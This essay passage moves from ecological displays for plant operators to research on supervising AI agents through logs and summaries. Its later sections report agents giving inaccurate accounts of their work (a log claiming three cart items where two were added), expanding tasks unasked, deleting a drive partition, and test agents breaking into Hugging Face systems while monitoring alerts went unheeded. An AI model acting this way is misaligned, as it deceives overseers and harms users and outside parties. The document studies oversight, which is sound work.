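Vicente tested these ideas on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a small simulated plant in which two reservoirs supply heated water. He and Rasmussen described their first results as preliminary support, and the experiment tested only one of their principles. Many laboratory studies have since reported benefits from ecological displays. But DURESS is simple enough for one person to understand completely, unlike a nuclear power station.

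In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) pointed out that earlier work on power plants had used university students or had not tested the full method. They therefore recruited six licensed crews from a working boiling-water reactor and put them in a full-scale simulator of it at Halden, Norway. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. They analysed only the turbine operators' work because they had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side.

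The operators used three types of display:

- The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels.
- The advanced displays kept the same plant diagrams, but process experts had added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings.
- The ecological displays showed constraints such as the balance of mass and energy.

The alarms were the same in all three. Each crew had six hours of training on the first day and an hour's refresher on the second, then worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of the scenarios. Each scenario ran for five to ten minutes before the first alarm and 30 to 40 minutes after it. A process expert watched and gave the operators points for actions that experts had agreed on in advance. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

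The ecological displays helped only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. In other situations, the differences between displays were negligible. This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in the scores.

An advantage before the alarm may be the most useful kind for a remote supervisor, because people on site often notice faults before an alarm sounds. Operators also did better with displays they had just learned than with copies of panels from their own plant, which is encouraging. But Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help after the alarm too, since that is when operators have to solve the problem. Perhaps the alarm showed operators where to look, whichever display they had.

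The experiment was small. Each operator used each of the three displays only once in each of the two types of scenario, so the important comparison is based on six runs per display. The expert who scored the operators watched them work and presumably knew which display they had. All the operators worked at screens, so the experiment doesn't show how any of the displays compares with being in the turbine hall.

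The results for situation awareness are less clear. The same research group found that the ecological displays improved awareness when operators had no procedure to rely on, but not when they had one. *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Kwok, 2007), a thesis that appears to come from the same experiment, reported comparable awareness with the new and traditional displays. These findings may differ because an average across all the scenarios could hide a benefit in half of them. Kwok expected operators to gain more from the displays with training and experience, but the operators' six or seven hours of training were too few to test that.

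In 2008 the nuclear industry had not widely adopted ecological displays, and Lau and colleagues thought the lack of realistic tests was one reason. Their result is encouraging, but establishing how much earlier operators notice a fault would take a larger replication with raters who can't see the display.

### Too few sensors

An ecological display needs more measurements than an ordinary one, because it can check a relationship only if it has a value for every quantity involved. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* applied the abstraction hierarchy to a plant whose important variables might be unreliable or impossible to measure. Reising's 1999 doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, examined how the location and reliability of instruments affected people using an ecological display.

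Experiments compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. People diagnosed failures best when they had the ecological display and as many instruments as it could use. The display's advantage could disappear when the instruments were barely adequate.

The invented tank shows how this might happen. Suppose the owner saves money by leaving out the outflow meter, and the display's software instead calculates the outflow by subtracting the rise in the level from the inflow. If 2 litres a minute are leaking and the level is steady, the software calculates that 10 litres a minute are leaving through the outlet, when the true figure is 8. The two bars match, the line is vertical, and the operator sees a healthy tank. The software has assumed that the inflow, outflow and level agree, which is what the operator was supposed to check. Two dials and a blank space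 for the third would at least have shown that the outflow was unknown.

A company that plans to supervise a plant remotely should therefore list the relationships it wants to show and check that each quantity in them has its own sensor. The display should mark any values that are calculated instead of measured. If the company buys the display first and fits it to the existing sensors, the result could look attractive but conceal faults.

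Even in a well-instrumented plant, some informal signals will come from problems that don't visibly disturb any relationship between the measurements. Friction in a burning pump seal wastes power, but this might show up only if the display also compared the motor's electricity use with the pump's output. The waste would still have to be large enough to stand out from ordinary variation, and by then a person nearby might have smelled the seal for some time.

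The method also needs designers who understand the constraints. They can write equations for how mass and energy behave in a tank, but nobody can write one for the look on a patient's face. Vicente and Rasmussen thought it was unclear how well their principles would work outside process control, but they were optimistic because early versions existed for library searches and aviation.

### Finding unrecorded cues before moving a job

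Before a job moves, someone has to find out which cues people use, including those that no instrument shows. The most direct way is to watch them at work, as Mumaw and colleagues did at the nuclear plants. An observer can see an operator put a hand on a casing, open a door to listen or glance at a colleague, and can ask why while the operator still remembers.

A researcher could spend a month at a plant without seeing a serious fault, so observation is poor at catching cues for rare events. Interviews about past incidents can help fill that gap. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues analysed more than a hundred cases from firefighting, military operations and engineering design. They picked out unusual events and questioned the people who had made the decisions. Even in these situations, the experts often recognised what was going on and thought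 of a workable action without comparing alternatives.

Klein's technique is called the critical decision method. The interviewer asks for the story of one incident, then goes back through it to build a timeline and find the points where the person's understanding changed. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person saw, heard or smelled, what they expected to happen next, and what someone with less experience would have missed. These details matter because experts who recognise a situation at once may not have considered how they did it. For instance, an interviewer could have asked the deaf mill manager at Frogmore where he was standing, whether he was touching anything and what made him think of that bearing.

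Interviews have limitations too. Memories fade, and hindsight can distort them, as it may have done for the worried nurses. Experts leave out cues they use automatically, as most of the San Francisco tower controllers did with the landing gear. Choosing cases by incident also misses problems that people prevented, such as when a mechanic hears a rattle and tightens a bolt.

In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tried to shorten the delay between noticing something and explaining it. Their software records where a person looks while supervising two robots on six video feeds. It selects moments from the last five minutes when the person's gaze moved from one feed to another. For each moment, it can replay the video from five seconds before the shift, and the person explains why they looked away from the first feed and chose the second. A language model uses these explanations to suggest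 reasons for other shifts, and the person reviews a summary of the patterns. Zhou and colleagues found that some patterns were common to several people while others varied.

They asked people for explanations because a record of eye movements doesn't show why someone looked. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* also warns against relying on such records alone. Eye trackers are particularly unsuited to informal signals that aren't visual. An engineer who smells hot oil may keep looking at the same dial while deciding what to do.

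Whom the designers interview also matters. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, is modernizing the control system for its accelerators. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets out design rules based partly on two rounds of interviews, the first with operators in the main control room and the second with people such as machine experts, engineers and physicists. These experts may need different information than the operators do to diagnose the same machine. Where supervision is about to move off site, designers should probably also interview cleaners, security guards and maintenance staff, who may pass the equipment more often than its operators do.

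Hill and colleagues give priority to the operators who use the system all day, and plan to revise the guide at least once a year based on feedback. These revisions could bring operators' own adaptations into the official design, but may come too late for an operator who needs a reminder during the current shift. The ASM Consortium's *Defining Interaction Requirements for Operators* (2009) offers companies practical advice on which methods suit a control room renovation and which suit a control system upgrade.

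None of these methods can find a cue for a fault that has never happened. A company could learn more by running the remote centre alongside the existing crew for several months before moving anyone. Both teams would log every problem, when they first suspected it and what made them suspicious. When the crew on site suspected a problem first, the designers would have a specific cue to replace. They would also learn where the display had helped the remote team notice a problem sooner. The trial should last long enough to include different seasons, night shifts and at least one difficult start-up, because almost any dashboard would look adequate during a quiet fortnight.

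## AI agents supervised through logs and summaries

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Supervision is always remote, because an agent has no site to visit and gives off no sound or smell. Its supervisor sees the finished work, a log of the steps and the agent's own summary of what it did.

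Unlike a pump or a reservoir, an agent writes a summary of its own work, and that summary can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants had an agent put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant's order grew to include garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

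### What programmers used to notice

Much of the research on supervising agents concerns programming. When people wrote all the code, they learned about each other's work without formally reviewing it. A colleague might hesitate when asked whether a feature was finished, or ask over lunch how the old billing code handled refunds. A programmer adding a feature might notice odd code nearby and ask who had written it. None of the studies below counted how many faults people found in these ways, so the value of this informal contact is a plausible guess.

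An agent's writing may show no hesitation even when the agent is wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, but said it sounded so confident that they could not tell when.

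Developers who write less code also come across odd code by chance less often. One interviewee who wanted to change something as small as a font size first had to spend a long time working out the agent's code. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own codebase.

Developers have found at least one new informal signal in how long an agent takes. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent at work, but some became suspicious if it ran for unusually long or needed unusually many exchanges. One had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Supervisors can still use this signal remotely because they only need to time the agent.

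### The argument that agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent products make people worse at checking them. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it often stops to ask for permission. After approving many requests, people stop looking closely and rely on quick judgements, such as whether a plan sounds sensible. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, which brings on the out-of-the-loop problem while they still have to authorise the agent's next step.

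The August 2026 paper also describes a danger that did not exist in the process plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers commonly use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make the supervisors even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment. They cite research on automation and on people using chatbots, complaints from developers who find the work stultifying, and the interview study of 17 developers that Passi co-wrote. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent.

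This is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, because a direct test would have to follow the same people for months and measure how many errors they caught. The danger from training is an inference. The paper calls it a "potential" feedback loop and does not identify a product in which anyone has observed the whole loop.

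### Do plans help?

Some products show the user a plan before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happened when people took part in an agent's planning and step-by-step execution. The 248 participants used the agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. They corrected some faulty plans and steps, but their trust did not match how well the agent had done, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible. Taking part was also tiring, and in some tasks it made the plan worse. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so their plans may be wrong less often, but the wrong ones are probably no easier to recognise.

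An agent may also depart from a good plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes agents that interpreted a plan differently from the developer or expanded the task on their own. Yet several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.

### Do activity feeds help?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a fuller display in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan, summaries, screenshots and a description of every action.

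In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. A pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a search for tuna recipes in five of ten, and a calculation of savings on aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them got the right answer.

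The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

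The researchers then linked the checklist to the full log and compared this version with the original display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the original display and 77% (37 of 48) with the linked one. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the entire difference came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display.

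With the new display, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who missed an error were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green ticks on the checklist may have reassured them. If the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist ticked it too.

### Checking without finding the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people miss errors. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

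In one task, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
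|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

Most failures therefore happened while people were checking. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, much like the paper-machine crew with their thin spot. Participants were also usually confident when they had failed, giving a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses for which confidence was recorded.

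People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged supervision by how busy people looked could therefore misjudge it. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good checking from bad.

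A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came after the visible failure. Six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The experiment supports part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so losing programming skill would probably make someone a worse supervisor. But people who often used agents did no worse than people who seldom did, so there is no sign that using agents had already made them worse supervisors. This comparison is a weak test because it relied on 36 people's descriptions of their own habits.

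The overall rate of 39% would not carry over to other work, because it depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task. The stakes were also low, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard for that reason.

### Do pauses help?

An agent can also stop and wait for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 30.8% of whom said they reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped or gave up on the reasoning the agent displayed because there was too much of it. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred check-ins at important milestones. These figures don't show whether pausing at each milestone would catch more errors than pausing at each step.

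Pauses matter most before irreversible actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Most of the data could not be recovered. A pause would have prevented this only if the user had understood what the command would do. The 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) wanted to be able to limit, observe and reverse an agent's actions before giving it more freedom.

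### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI gives dates for what its staff noticed before and after:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not necessary.
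- On 5 July another alert followed an outage of an internal service. Staff found that agents had compromised the service, took it offline and made changes. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.
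- On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some login credentials that it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

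As in Marshall, outsiders recognised the emergency first. OpenAI's instruments raised alarms and people investigated them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of what the agents were doing. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Two companies, each with half of the evidence, finally made the connection by talking to each other.

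There is little independent evidence about how OpenAI's staff responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes all three of OpenAI's alerts and the discovery on 20 July.

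### The case for supervising software

In some ways, software should be easier to supervise than a machine, because a log can record all of an agent's actions and other programs can search it without fatigue. A smell disperses, and nobody can rerun the night at Marshall to see what would have happened if the operator had stopped the pumps.

Researchers can also replay a recorded run and change one decision, a method *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses to test AI supervisors. The supervising model sees the task, everything the agent has done so far and the irreversible action it is about to take. It can let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the action with another. The test penalizes the supervisor for missing a mistake and for spoiling a run that would have succeeded, so it measures both misses and false alarms. Few of the studies of physical workplaces could measure both.

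Employers could test human supervisors in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor notices them, and giving supervisors who miss too many a break or retraining. Like staged faults, though, planted errors cover only foreseen problems.

Automated review has also shown some promise on real incidents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Hugging Face ended the attack with help from an AI model. OpenAI later ran its own automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI had not used this reviewer on the agents under test, and flagging dangerous actions in an incident the company already understood is easier than catching them in a new one.

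A reviewing program also needs a complete record that the agent cannot alter. If it reads only the agent's summary, it can be misled just as the person with the garlic puffs was. A second model may share the first one's blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Even a complete record of an agent's actions leaves out what the user wanted. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed the assumption. A program could check every line of the log and find no error unless it also had the family's state of residence. A colleague planning the same trip might have known where the family lived, or asked.

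Someone also has to act on what the tools find, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but argue that they cannot make up for supervisors who are exhausted or do not understand the work. They recommend that people regularly do their job without AI, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators. Programmers who did this would also come across some odd code by chance, as they used to, but would lose some of the time that agents are supposed to save.
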